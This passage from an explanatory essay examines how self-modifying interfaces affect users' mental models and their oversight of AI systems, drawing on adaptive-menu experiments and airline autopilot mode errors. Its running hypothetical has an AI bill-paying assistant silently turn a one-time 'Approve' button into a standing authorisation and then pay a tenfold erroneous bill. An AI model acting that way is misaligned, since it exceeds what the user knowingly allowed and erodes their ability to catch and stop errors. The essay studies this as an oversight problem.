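# Self-modifying AI interfaces and users' ability to oversee them

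## How an interface can change itself, and what oversight needs from its user

A self-modifying interface is a user interface whose layout, controls, tools or behaviour the system changes during use. For example, an assistant that pays household bills might show a form in March with the electricity company's name, the amount, the date and an "Approve" button that sends one payment. In April the assistant shortens the form. The company, amount and button stay in place, but the button now authorises every later bill from that company, whatever the sum. A line of text above the button states this correctly. The user has paid this bill before, so they check the amount and press the button. In June the company misreads a meter and sends a bill for ten times the usual sum, and the assistant pays it.

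The user misread what they were approving because they assumed the button still did what it had done in March. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents with AI coding agents, cites earlier security research which found that permission dialogs often fail to convey what they grant, which is a problem even when they stay the same. A dialog that changes between uses adds a second problem, because the user's experience with the old version now misleads them.

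### What can change, and who controls the change

The April form has a new presentation (layout and wording), a new function (a standing authorisation, absent in March) and new behaviour (pressing the same button has a different effect). Any of these can change without the others. The menus of Microsoft Office 2000 hid and revealed commands according to use, but each command still did the same thing. ChatGPT's Intelligent UI, which Pathak (2026) tried on everyday tasks in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, generates interactive controls inside the chat, so functions appear that no designer drew beforehand. An airline autopilot can switch modes and respond differently to a control that looks the same.

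A user can see a new layout or button, even if they don't understand it. But a change in the interface's behaviour may not appear on the screen, in which case the user finds out from the result.

Who makes the change also matters. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) sorts interfaces on this basis. A static interface does not change during use. The system controls the change in an adaptive interface, the user controls it in an adaptable one, and they share control in a mixed-initiative one. The April form is adaptive. It would have been adaptable if the user had turned on standing authorisation in the settings, and mixed-initiative if the assistant had proposed the new form and waited for an answer.

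*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out when a system should act on its own guess about what the user wants. Its example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an action, *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action, and *L* is what the user loses from an unwanted one, then acting has a higher expected value than not acting when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*). If the loss from an unwanted standing authorisation is nine times the gain from a wanted one, the assistant should not switch forms on its own unless it is more than 90% sure that the user wants the switch.

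The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the designer counts in *L*. Harm to the user's beliefs about the form is harder to count than annoyance, and a designer who leaves it out will set the threshold too low. Horvitz also wanted users to have an efficient way to start and end the automation directly, since a system that guesses will sometimes guess badly.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether interfaces should change themselves. Findlater and McGrenere describe one side as wanting simple, predictable mechanisms that keep users in control, and the other as believing that a good enough algorithm would free users to focus on their work instead of their tools. The same tension has returned with generative models. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) describes it as a tension between relevance and predictability,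 because showing different functions at different moments can make an interface more useful but also harder to anticipate.

### Mental models, modes and oversight

A mental model is what a user believes about how a system works. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by Norman, says a mental model's purpose is to let the user understand and anticipate what the system will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the US National Academies, adds that a user can "run" the model, trying out actions mentally before choosing one. The review also separates knowledge of the task, the interface and the system's inner workings. The person paying the electricity bill was right about the task (pay the company) and the interface (press the button), but wrong about what pressing the button did inside the system.

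An agent is an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions. The most important part of a person's mental model of an agent is the boundary they rely on when deciding whether it may go ahead without asking again. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* calls this boundary the perceived control contract. Sometimes a technical barrier enforces it. Sometimes it is only an instruction that the model reads at every turn, or a habit that the person has picked up from watching the agent.

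A mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets an input or how it behaves. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a tape gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in its video-recorder mode and "mute" is a television command. The buttons don't show the current mode, so the viewer has to remember which one they pressed last. Mode confusion is a false belief, like this viewer's, about which mode a system is in. An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error takes both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that gives one input several meanings.

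Andre and Degani list what a person needs to predict a machine's next move: an accurate model of its states and of what moves it between them, a way to sense the events that trigger those moves, and a way to keep track of the current state. They add that the display should show the current state so that the user doesn't have to remember it. The remote control fails only this last requirement. It always has the same four modes, and its owner can learn all of them. A self-modifying interface can add a fifth mode, which makes the owner's model of the states wrong too, however well they keep track of the current one.

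Oversight is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it in time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve;
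- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it through, which rules out someone too tired or bored to pay attention;
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for high-risk systems also fit the electricity bill reasonably well. The user was alert and meant well, but the April form took away epistemic access, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes for interface designers as knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. If the form had also dropped the "Cancel" button, the user would have lost causal power too. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it,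 interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

### The argument in four links

The worry about self-modifying interfaces is a causal claim, and each step of it needs its own evidence.

1. The system changes. The evidence here is a record, such as a log or a version history, of what changed, when, and on whose initiative. Users' recollections are a poor substitute, since Norman found that people forget the details of systems, especially ones they have not used for some time.
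2. The user's mental model goes out of date. This takes a belief that was true before the change and false after it. General confusion is not enough. Researchers have to find out what users believe, and Norman is firm that this means going to the users, with experiments and observation, because a designer's idea of what users think may be quite wrong.
3. The user predicts wrongly. An outdated belief does no harm to someone who reads the screen afresh each time. Good evidence would be a forecast that the user makes before the system acts, or an action that makes sense only if the user expects the old behaviour.
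4. The user intervenes late or not at all. Here researchers need a clock: when the fault began, when the user noticed, when they acted, and the last moment at which acting would have helped. They also need a comparison with people whose interface did not change, because those people miss faults too.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. Complaints about a new layout show that something changed and that users disliked it, but not whether they would have missed a wrong payment. Evidence linking users' beliefs to their interventions is especially thin. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) notes that researchers regard incomplete or inconsistent mental models as a key obstacle to effective control, but that earlier work on AI writing assistants had not examined whether people with different mental models differ in how well they oversee the system.

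Agents also shorten the time available. A user surprised by a word processor can usually undo the last step, but *Losing and Reclaiming Control* points out that users often have to correct an agent after it has already changed something real. The person with the electricity bill could have cancelled the authorisation at any time in April or May, had they known of it, but by the time the June payment surprised them, the money had gone.

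### Why a usable interface can still be hard to oversee

Companies that redesign an interface tend to ask whether people can use it and whether they like it. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (International Organization for Standardization, 2018) gives the standard definition of usability, which has three components: effectiveness (how accurately and completely users reach their goals), efficiency (what resources this takes) and satisfaction (how far users' responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations).

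The new payment form would do well on all of them if tested in April. The right company received the right amount, and the user had fewer fields to check and was probably pleased. ISO notes that users may be unaware of a use error, and a user who does not know about an error will not rate the form lower because of it. The standard also lists avoidance of harm as an outcome separate from usability.

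ISO's definition of usability leaves the goals open, so a tester could specify "notice a wrong bill and stop it" as the goal, and effectiveness at that goal would be a fair measure of oversight. The tester would have to choose that goal and stage a fault, because a test in which everything works and the only goal is to pay the bill doesn't measure oversight.

Users' sense of control is no better a guide. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. Someone with such a button may feel entirely in charge. Users can also have more control than they feel they have. Norman watched experienced calculator users press "clear" several times, on machines that did not need clearing, because they did not trust the device or their own understanding of it.

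### The case for interfaces that change

Those calculators never changed, and neither did the remote control. Norman was describing users of ordinary, fixed machines when he concluded that most people's understanding of the devices they use is "surprisingly meager", full of gaps and inconsistencies. Keeping an interface unchanged does not make its users' beliefs about it true, and may even protect a false belief if the user has no reason to look again. A person who has pressed the same "Approve" button every month for five years may read the form no more closely than the user in April did.

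In Norman's account, users also keep revising their mental models until they get a workable result. An outdated model may therefore be temporary, depending largely on whether the interface changes faster than users can catch up. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) holds that users should not have to remember anything about the system's earlier status to intervene successfully. If the display meets that requirement, an outdated memory of the screen should do little harm, even when the interface changes faster than users can learn it.

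One argument for adaptation is that an interface fitted to the person and the moment is easier to supervise. Software keeps gaining features, and Findlater and McGrenere note that most people use a small fraction of them and must sort through the rest. Sterz and colleagues count adaptability among the design features that can help oversight. For example, the overseer might slow the system's output down or add information to the display. The overseer makes these changes, so the examples support adaptable interfaces more directly than adaptive ones. But Sterz and colleagues also suggest that epistemic access could improve if the system itself picked out the cases most in need of review.

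*The Interface of Theseus* (Bernstein, 2026) argues for "just-in-time interfaces" that software builds for one task and then throws away. Bernstein grants that they sacrifice familiarity and that earlier adaptive interfaces largely failed with users, but expects people to adopt them because they are useful, as people adopted the file-sharing program Napster although it was confusing. Popularity would not make such a system easy to oversee. More relevant to oversight is Bernstein's point that an interface built on the spot can bring together information that now sits in separate applications. Suppose a fraudster sends the July electricity bill, with the company's name, a plausible amount and a new account number. Even a user who knew the March form perfectly would have pressed "Approve", because that form had no field for the account number. An assistant that can write its own form could compare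 the bill with earlier payments and put the changed account number at the top, in red, with the old one beside it.

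## Menus that rearrange themselves: Microsoft Office 2000 and the laboratory tests

Menus in Microsoft Office 2000 first opened in a short version that showed only some of the commands. Users could open the full menu, which always contained every command, by keeping the mouse over the short one for a few seconds or clicking an arrow at the bottom. Any command they chose from the full menu appeared in the short menu next time, and disappeared from it again if they stopped using it.

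Office chose what to show in the short menus from a record of each person's habits, which researchers call a user model. Findlater and McGrenere note that users could not view or edit this record. They could turn the adaptive menus off or reset the data. If a colleague borrowed the computer for a week and filled the short menus with other commands, the owner could not delete just that week's data. The owner had to wait for the colleague's commands to drop out or reset the whole record, which also erased the owner's own habits.

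### Shneiderman and Maes

Researchers were already arguing about this kind of software. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. The case against software agents, according to the press release for the second conference, CHI 97 (1997), was that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

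Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. His main concern was that users be willing to take responsibility for what they did with an interface, so he wanted them to understand the display and predict what it would do.

Maes argued for agents that learn a person's habits and act on them unprompted, because computers were getting more complex, their users were getting less expert, and overloaded people have to delegate. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it. She accepted that delegating means giving up control over details, but insisted that "users must never feel out of control".

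Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they spoke, Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

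Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that software could adapt below the surface as long as what people see stayed predictable. For example, a computer constantly changes how it lays out files on its disk, but a user who saves a file can still get it back.

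They still disagreed about how serious mistakes are. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had concentrated on cases where errors do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can only do what they have rehearsed. Operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help.

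Office's menus only partly met these standards. Their errors were minor, as Maes wanted, since a hidden command delayed the user by a few seconds. But the menus adapted the part of the interface that people looked at, which Shneiderman wanted to keep stable. They also broke a rule from one of Maes's own slides, "Make the user model available to the user". Shneiderman quoted the rule with approval and complained that most work on agents ignored it.

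### An adaptive menu over six selections

Shneiderman ended with a plea for experiments with real users. Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 experiment compared static, adaptive and adaptable versions of a split menu, which puts a few commands above a dividing line for quick access and the rest below. Sears and Shneiderman had introduced the design in *Split Menus* (1994), with two studies in ordinary workplaces and a controlled experiment. They chose the commands for the top section in advance from records of use, and the section stayed fixed.

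Findlater and McGrenere wanted the rule for the adaptive version to be as predictable as they could make it. Findlater (2004) describes it in full in *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus*. Four commands sit above the line, two in "frequency" places for commands the user picks often and two in "recency" places for commands the user picked recently. If the user picks a command that is already above the line, nothing moves. If they pick one from below, it takes a recency place and displaces one of the four.

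To choose which command to remove, the program compares the recency command that has gone unused longest with the frequency command that has the fewest uses. If the recency command has fewer uses, the program removes it. Otherwise, the program removes the frequency command and gives its place to the recency command.

Suppose a menu begins with Save (9 uses) and Print (4) in the frequency places, and Open (3) and Close (2) in the recency places. The user picked Close more recently than Open, and has never picked Page Setup, which is below the line. Commands keep their usual order within each section.

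| Selection | User picks | Above the line afterwards | Command that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Open, Close, Save, Print | |
| 1 | Save | Open, Close, Save, Print | None |
| 2 | Page Setup | Close, Save, Page Setup, Print | Open (3 uses, against 4 for Print) |
| 3 | Open | Open, Save, Page Setup, Print | Close (2, against 4 for Print) |
| 4 | Close | Open, Close, Save, Print | Page Setup (1, against 4 for Print) |
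| 5 | Page Setup | Open, Close, Save, Page Setup | Print (4, level with Open) |
| 6 | Print | Open, Save, Page Setup, Print | Close (3, against 4 for Open) |

After the fourth selection, the menu looks the same as it did at the start. The user then picks Page Setup, as they did at the second selection. That time Open disappeared, but now Print does, because the user has chosen Open once since then. The menu doesn't show usage counts, so a user who wanted to predict the change would need to remember how often and how recently they had used each command. Save, the command they use most, stays in the top section but shifts between third and second place three times in six selections.

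### What 27 students did with it

Findlater and McGrenere tested the menus on 27 undergraduates, each of whom used all three versions. In the static version, the experimenters put the four commands participants would use most often in the task above the line and left them there. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty, and participants could fill it by clicking arrows.

The experimenters built the task from 200 consecutive menu selections, about four weeks' worth, that an administrative assistant had made in Microsoft Word. They replaced the command names with the names of cities, drinks and other things, so that experience with Word wouldn't help. The screen showed the name of an item, the participant found and clicked it, and the next name appeared. Participants went through the sequence twice with each menu, and the experimenters compared the times for the second run.

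| Menu | Seconds for 200 selections, all 27 | Seconds, the 22 who customised | Liked best | Found most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 306.5 | 301.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable | 318.8 | 300.7 | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 331.6 | 326.9 | 8 | 15 |

The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one, regardless of which participants used first. The gap was 8%, or about an eighth of a second per selection. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one, except among participants who used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five people who failed to customise their menus properly were in that group, and Findlater and McGrenere suspect that they had not yet seen why customising was worthwhile.

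These comparisons put the adaptive menu at a disadvantage. The static menu was better than any a software company could ship, because no designer knows a user's next 200 selections. The times for the adaptable menu also leave out customising, which took 142 seconds on average. Customisers gained 26 seconds per 200 selections over the adaptive menu, so they would need more than 1,000 selections, or about five months at the assistant's pace, to make up the time spent customising.

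A fairer comparison for the adaptive menu is an ordinary menu with nothing above the line, which is what the adaptable menu was before anyone customised it. On the first run, participants took 411 seconds with the uncustomised menu and 354 with the adaptive one. Some of the adaptive menu's advantage probably came from its starting layout, which was the same as the ideal static menu's.

Participants were poor judges of their own speed. Sixteen of the 27 thought the adaptable menu made them most efficient, although it was never significantly faster than the static menu. Findlater and McGrenere had no firm explanation but suggested that having control makes people feel they perform better.

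Office's own menus also did badly in longer use. *A field evaluation of an adaptable two-interface design for feature-rich software* (2007) compared Word 2000's adaptive menus with a version that users tailored themselves. Most people tailored it effectively and found the software easier to navigate and learn that way. But critics of the study objected that the tailored version also had far fewer commands. People may have liked having less to look through, regardless of who chose the commands.

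### Copying a button instead of moving it

The same split menu helped users in 1994 and slowed them down in 2004. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), suspect that the pace of change explains this. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed at most once a session, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection. Change hurts most when users already know where things are. An adaptive menu from 1985 also worked well despite drastic rearrangement, but it had over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to learn by position.

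Gajos and colleagues then built three kinds of adaptation into Microsoft Word:

- The split interface copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were.
- The moving interface took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons along.
- The visual pop-out interface left everything in place and coloured the useful buttons magenta.

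In theory, the moving interface should have saved the most effort, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. Twenty-six volunteers tried the split, moving and pop-out interfaces, along with a non-adaptive version, on realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart and editing a poster. They preferred the split interface. Many found the pop-out version's magenta distracting, and some became disoriented when the moving interface removed buttons from a menu. Task times varied too much to show which design was faster, so the researchers ran a second experiment, without the pop-out version, in which eight colleagues simply clicked the buttons they were shown. The split interface was significantly faster than the non-adaptive version, while the moving interface's advantage fell just short of significance.

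The split interface probably succeeded because what users had already learned still worked. They could ignore the extra toolbar and carry on as before. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call this elective adaptation, as opposed to the mandatory kind that users can't ignore. The drawback is that users have to look at the extra area to find out whether it helps. In the 2006 experiment, they ignored a useful copy between 7% and 19% of the time.

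A menu can also adapt by changing when commands appear, so users can still find them where they expect. Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues tested menus in which the most likely commands appear immediately and the others fade in, all in their usual positions. In two experiments with 48 users, these menus were faster than static ones when the predictions were good and not significantly slower when they were bad.

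Elective adaptation would have helped the person with the electricity bill. The assistant could have kept the March form and offered the standing authorisation in a separate, marked panel, so that a user who never looked at the panel would still have been right about what "Approve" did.

### Accuracy against predictability

A designer who sets aside an adaptive area still has to choose what goes in it. A simple rule, such as "show the last eight buttons used", is easy to learn but often wrong. A machine-learning system may be right more often, but in ways users cannot follow. In 2008, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested whether accuracy or predictability matters more in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They defined accuracy as the share of the time that the adaptive toolbar contained the button the user needed. They considered an algorithm predictable if users could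 easily model its strategy in their heads.

Each of 23 participants used four toolbars. Two followed the recently-used rule, and two changed at random to represent the worst case of an algorithm that users cannot understand. In each pair, one toolbar was 50% accurate and the other 70%. The experimenters fixed the sequence of target buttons beforehand. For the random toolbars, they also scripted the contents so that the target button appeared often enough to meet the set accuracy.

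The screen showed a picture of a button, and participants had to find and click that button, either in its usual pop-up menu or on the adaptive toolbar if it was there. The toolbar held eight buttons and replaced at most one at a time. It was far enough from the ordinary buttons that participants had to look over at it deliberately. Each set had 60 targets, and the researchers excluded the first ten from the performance figures. Afterwards, participants rated statements from 1 to 7.

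| Toolbar | Seconds per set | "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 1.95 | 3.19 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 2.64 | 4.27 |
| Recently used, 50% accurate | 199 | 3.24 | 4.41 |
| Recently used, 70% accurate | 177 | 4.24 | 5.05 |

Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the average time from 197 to 177 seconds. Making the toolbar predictable had no significant effect on speed. People also used the toolbar more when it was more accurate. When it held the right button, they clicked it there 71% of the time at the lower accuracy and 86% at the higher. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use, but they were wrong about use and several of the satisfaction ratings.

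Both predictability and accuracy made participants feel more in control. When the toolbar updated at random, higher accuracy raised the average control rating by more than a point, almost to the level of the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy. These participants still had little idea when the toolbar would help them. A designer could therefore meet Maes's demand that users never feel out of control by making an opaque system more accurate, without making it much easier to predict.

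In interviews, most participants correctly described the recently-used rule, although a few thought the toolbar showed the buttons they used most often. That belief was wrong, but it would have given the right answer much of the time. After the random conditions, 11 of the 23 participants volunteered that the toolbar was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. But participants often assumed it had a purpose, and that the algorithm was trying to "guess" or "help".

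This was a fairly sensible mistake. The experimenters had arranged for the right button to be on the toolbar at least half the time, as a good prediction method might have done. The participants inferred from the toolbar's usefulness that it followed a strategy, but it didn't, so they could not have worked out when to rely on it.

Predictability did seem to help users avoid some wasted looks at the adaptive toolbar. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 16 participants in some extra sets. Participants who looked at the toolbar with no idea what was on it should have failed to find the button about 40% of the time, averaged over the two accuracy levels. They failed 41% of the time with random updates and 34% with the recently-used rule. The sample was too small to settle the matter, but this is the only measurement in the experiment that comes close to recording what users predicted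 before they saw whether they were right.

Two of the researchers, Gajos and Weld, accept in *Usable AI* (2008) that complex algorithms make it harder for people to form adequate mental models, but argue that large enough gains may outweigh this. That is reasonable for toolbars, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gains must be, since it tested only two levels of accuracy and two extremes of predictability. Gajos and colleagues also warn that more accuracy cannot fully make up for less predictability, or the reverse, because the two affect different parts of users' satisfaction.

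### What button-finding can measure

In the tests that timed people finding buttons, the screen showed participants which button to press. They never had to judge whether they should press it, and nothing went wrong that they could have stopped. The experiments record exactly how each interface changed, and the interviews and eye tracking give some evidence of what users believed and expected. The studies provide no evidence about whether an outdated belief makes someone intervene too late.

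The accuracy result is especially hard to apply to agents. When the adaptive toolbar guessed wrong, the button wasn't there, so the user noticed immediately and lost only the time it took to look. In Horvitz's terms, if that loss is about as large as the gain from a right guess, acting is worthwhile whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, so a 70% accurate toolbar is well worth having. The bill-paying assistant needed to be more than 90% sure before acting, and its mistakes may look just like its successes until the money is gone.

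Speed is a poor measure of predictability because someone who can't predict where a button will be can still find it by looking, and loses only a fraction of a second. But they can't see that a familiar button now does something else unless they read a notice on the screen. A company that timed users on a toolbar would rightly choose the accurate, opaque algorithm, but it would learn very little from the same test about an interface whose functions change.

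Experimenters could adapt the 2008 toolbar for a better test. Late in the session, they could make one of the copied buttons do slightly more than the original, say so on its label, and count how many participants noticed before clicking. They could run the test with both the random and the recently-used toolbar, at both levels of accuracy. If people checked less when the toolbar had usually been right, the condition in which they worked fastest might well be the one in which the fewest noticed the change.

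### Commands that users forget about

Adaptive menus can also affect what users know about the rest of the program. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, argued for measuring this awareness in addition to the usual performance measures, by testing whether people recognise commands they had not used.

Findlater and Gajos summarise a later experiment by the same researchers, which tested adaptive split menus at different levels of prediction accuracy. Users worked faster with highly accurate menus than with less accurate ones, but were less aware of the commands they had not needed. A follow-up found that high accuracy also hurt people's performance on new tasks.

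Letting users adapt the interface themselves may not solve this. Findlater's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, traces this idea to interviews with long-term users of software they could personalise themselves.

These researchers were mostly concerned with learning. Findlater and Gajos suggest that awareness matters more in complex software whose users should become experts, and less in programs that people open occasionally. Awareness also matters for oversight, because the controls people need to stop or reverse something are often ones they rarely use. Someone who presses "Approve" every month may never touch "Cancel authorisation". Under a rule like Office's, which drops commands from the short menu after a period without use, the cancel button would be among the first to disappear. The long menu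 would still contain it, but the user would have to remember that it existed and look for it. Designers can avoid this by exempting such controls from the rule, so that they stay in the same place.

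## Airline autopilots: mode confusion and automation surprise

Unlike the participants in the menu experiments, airline pilots have to watch an automated system act and step in when it goes wrong. For most of a flight, they watch the flight management system, a set of linked computers that helps plan the route, navigates, and steers the aircraft through the autopilot and automatic throttles. Researchers have studied how pilots work with it since the 1980s, partly because of accidents and near misses in which the equipment seems to have worked as designed.

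### How a mode changes without a command

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes the autopilot system in the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type a route into a keyboard unit, with altitudes and speeds, and the system works through these targets in order. They can also use the knobs on a separate control panel to set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and press a button for the mode that will reach it. Short labels on a flight display show which modes are active.

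The mode determines what the system holds steady and what it lets vary. In Vertical Speed mode it holds a rate of climb and lets the airspeed drift, while in Level Change mode it holds an airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. If a pilot in Vertical Speed mode asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft climbs at the requested rate but loses speed. Before it gets too slow, the system switches to Level Change without further input from the pilot and lowers the nose to recover the speed, so the aircraft climbs less steeply than the pilot asked.

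*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "indirect mode change" for cases where the system changes its own status and behaviour based on its internal logic, the conditions it senses and how it interprets the pilots' input. Many of these changes are routine. For example, when an aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot levels it off and switches to a mode that holds that altitude.

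Even when a pilot turns or presses something, the effect can depend on what the system was already doing. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. A320 pilots could start an "open descent", with the engines at idle, by dialling a lower altitude and then pulling the knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, dialling a lower one started the descent without the pull. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to its target, expected no change of mode, and so did not check the labels. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

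With both the altitude knob and the "Approve" button on the April payment form, a familiar action had an effect that the user did not expect. But the A320's designers had fixed the 200-foot rule in advance, and a pilot could have learned it.

### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Surprise was less common among pilots with earlier experience of a similar cockpit (42%) than among those without it (72%).

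Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often the switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change. Another 38 concerned how the system calculated and flew a descent. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer tried to regain the planned path by descending at 6,000 feet a minute.

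Sarter and Woods then designed a simulator experiment around the problems pilots had reported. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. During quiet stretches, the pilots answered questions about what the system would do.

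Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any routine task, such as changing the route or setting up a landing. The group did much worse when the situation was unusual or when they had to predict the system's behaviour.

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | The automatic throttles will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects them | 4 of 20 said so at once, and one of them could not explain why |
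| Predict the throttle labels during take-off | There are two, one after the other | 5 named both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet | 5 knew |
| Get out of the automatic approach mode | There are three ways | 3 knew all of them, 7 knew none |

The last task could be urgent, because air traffic control may tell a landing aircraft to turn away from another one. Several pilots suggested methods that would not have worked, such as pressing the approach button a second time.

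During the approach, the experimenters also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a screen is a poor way to warn people. Their conclusion is relevant to any interface that hides controls it classifies as unnecessary.

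Unlike the toolbar studies, this experiment asked people to predict what the system would do, and many of their predictions were wrong. Some of the questions were hypothetical, however, and a pilot who forgets to mention the throttles might still notice the levers moving. The experiment also tested whether the pilots had ever learned the rules, so it found incomplete beliefs rather than outdated ones.

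Some pilots were unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one commented afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest pilots can get by for years on a few familiar methods, because the situations that would expose a mistaken belief are rare and the displays do little to correct it.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots read short accounts of aircraft doing something unexpected and explained why it had happened. When an aircraft overshot a turn onto its final course, 83% of pilots gave only good explanations, because a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem and the cause was easy to imagine. Only 21% did so when an aircraft missed the altitudes that its crew had programmed for a descent, because the cause lay in calculations that the crew could not see. Pilots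 with more flying hours did no better. Fewer than one in 20 pilots had rated their own knowledge of the automation as small.

Experienced pilots learn ways to limit the problem. Soon after take-off in Sarter and Woods's simulated flight, participants could steer either with the panel of knobs or by programming the keyboard unit. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots chose the panel, while five of the six trainees chose the keyboard. The panel was quicker, let pilots keep their eyes up, and gave access to modes that mostly carried out a single command and then did nothing more until the next one. Pilots described "escaping" to it when the more automated modes became too complicated.

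### Two digits at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew had prepared for one approach but accepted another at short notice to avoid a delay. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, the captain briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

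The pilot could set the autopilot's descent as a slope in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. The two modes shared a knob and a small display window, and a push-button switched between them. A slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window left off the last two zeros. A label near the number showed the mode.

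At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute. On a 3.3-degree slope it descends 5.8 feet for every 100 feet it moves forward (the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058), or about 850 feet a minute. A descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute is almost four times as fast. The table shows the effect on an aircraft starting from 5,000 feet, as this one did, assuming it reaches the full rate immediately.

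| Seconds from start of descent | Altitude on a 3.3-degree path | Altitude at 3,300 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 ft | 5,000 ft |
| 15 | 4,790 ft | 4,180 ft |
| 30 | 4,580 ft | 3,350 ft |
| 43 | 4,390 ft | 2,640 ft |

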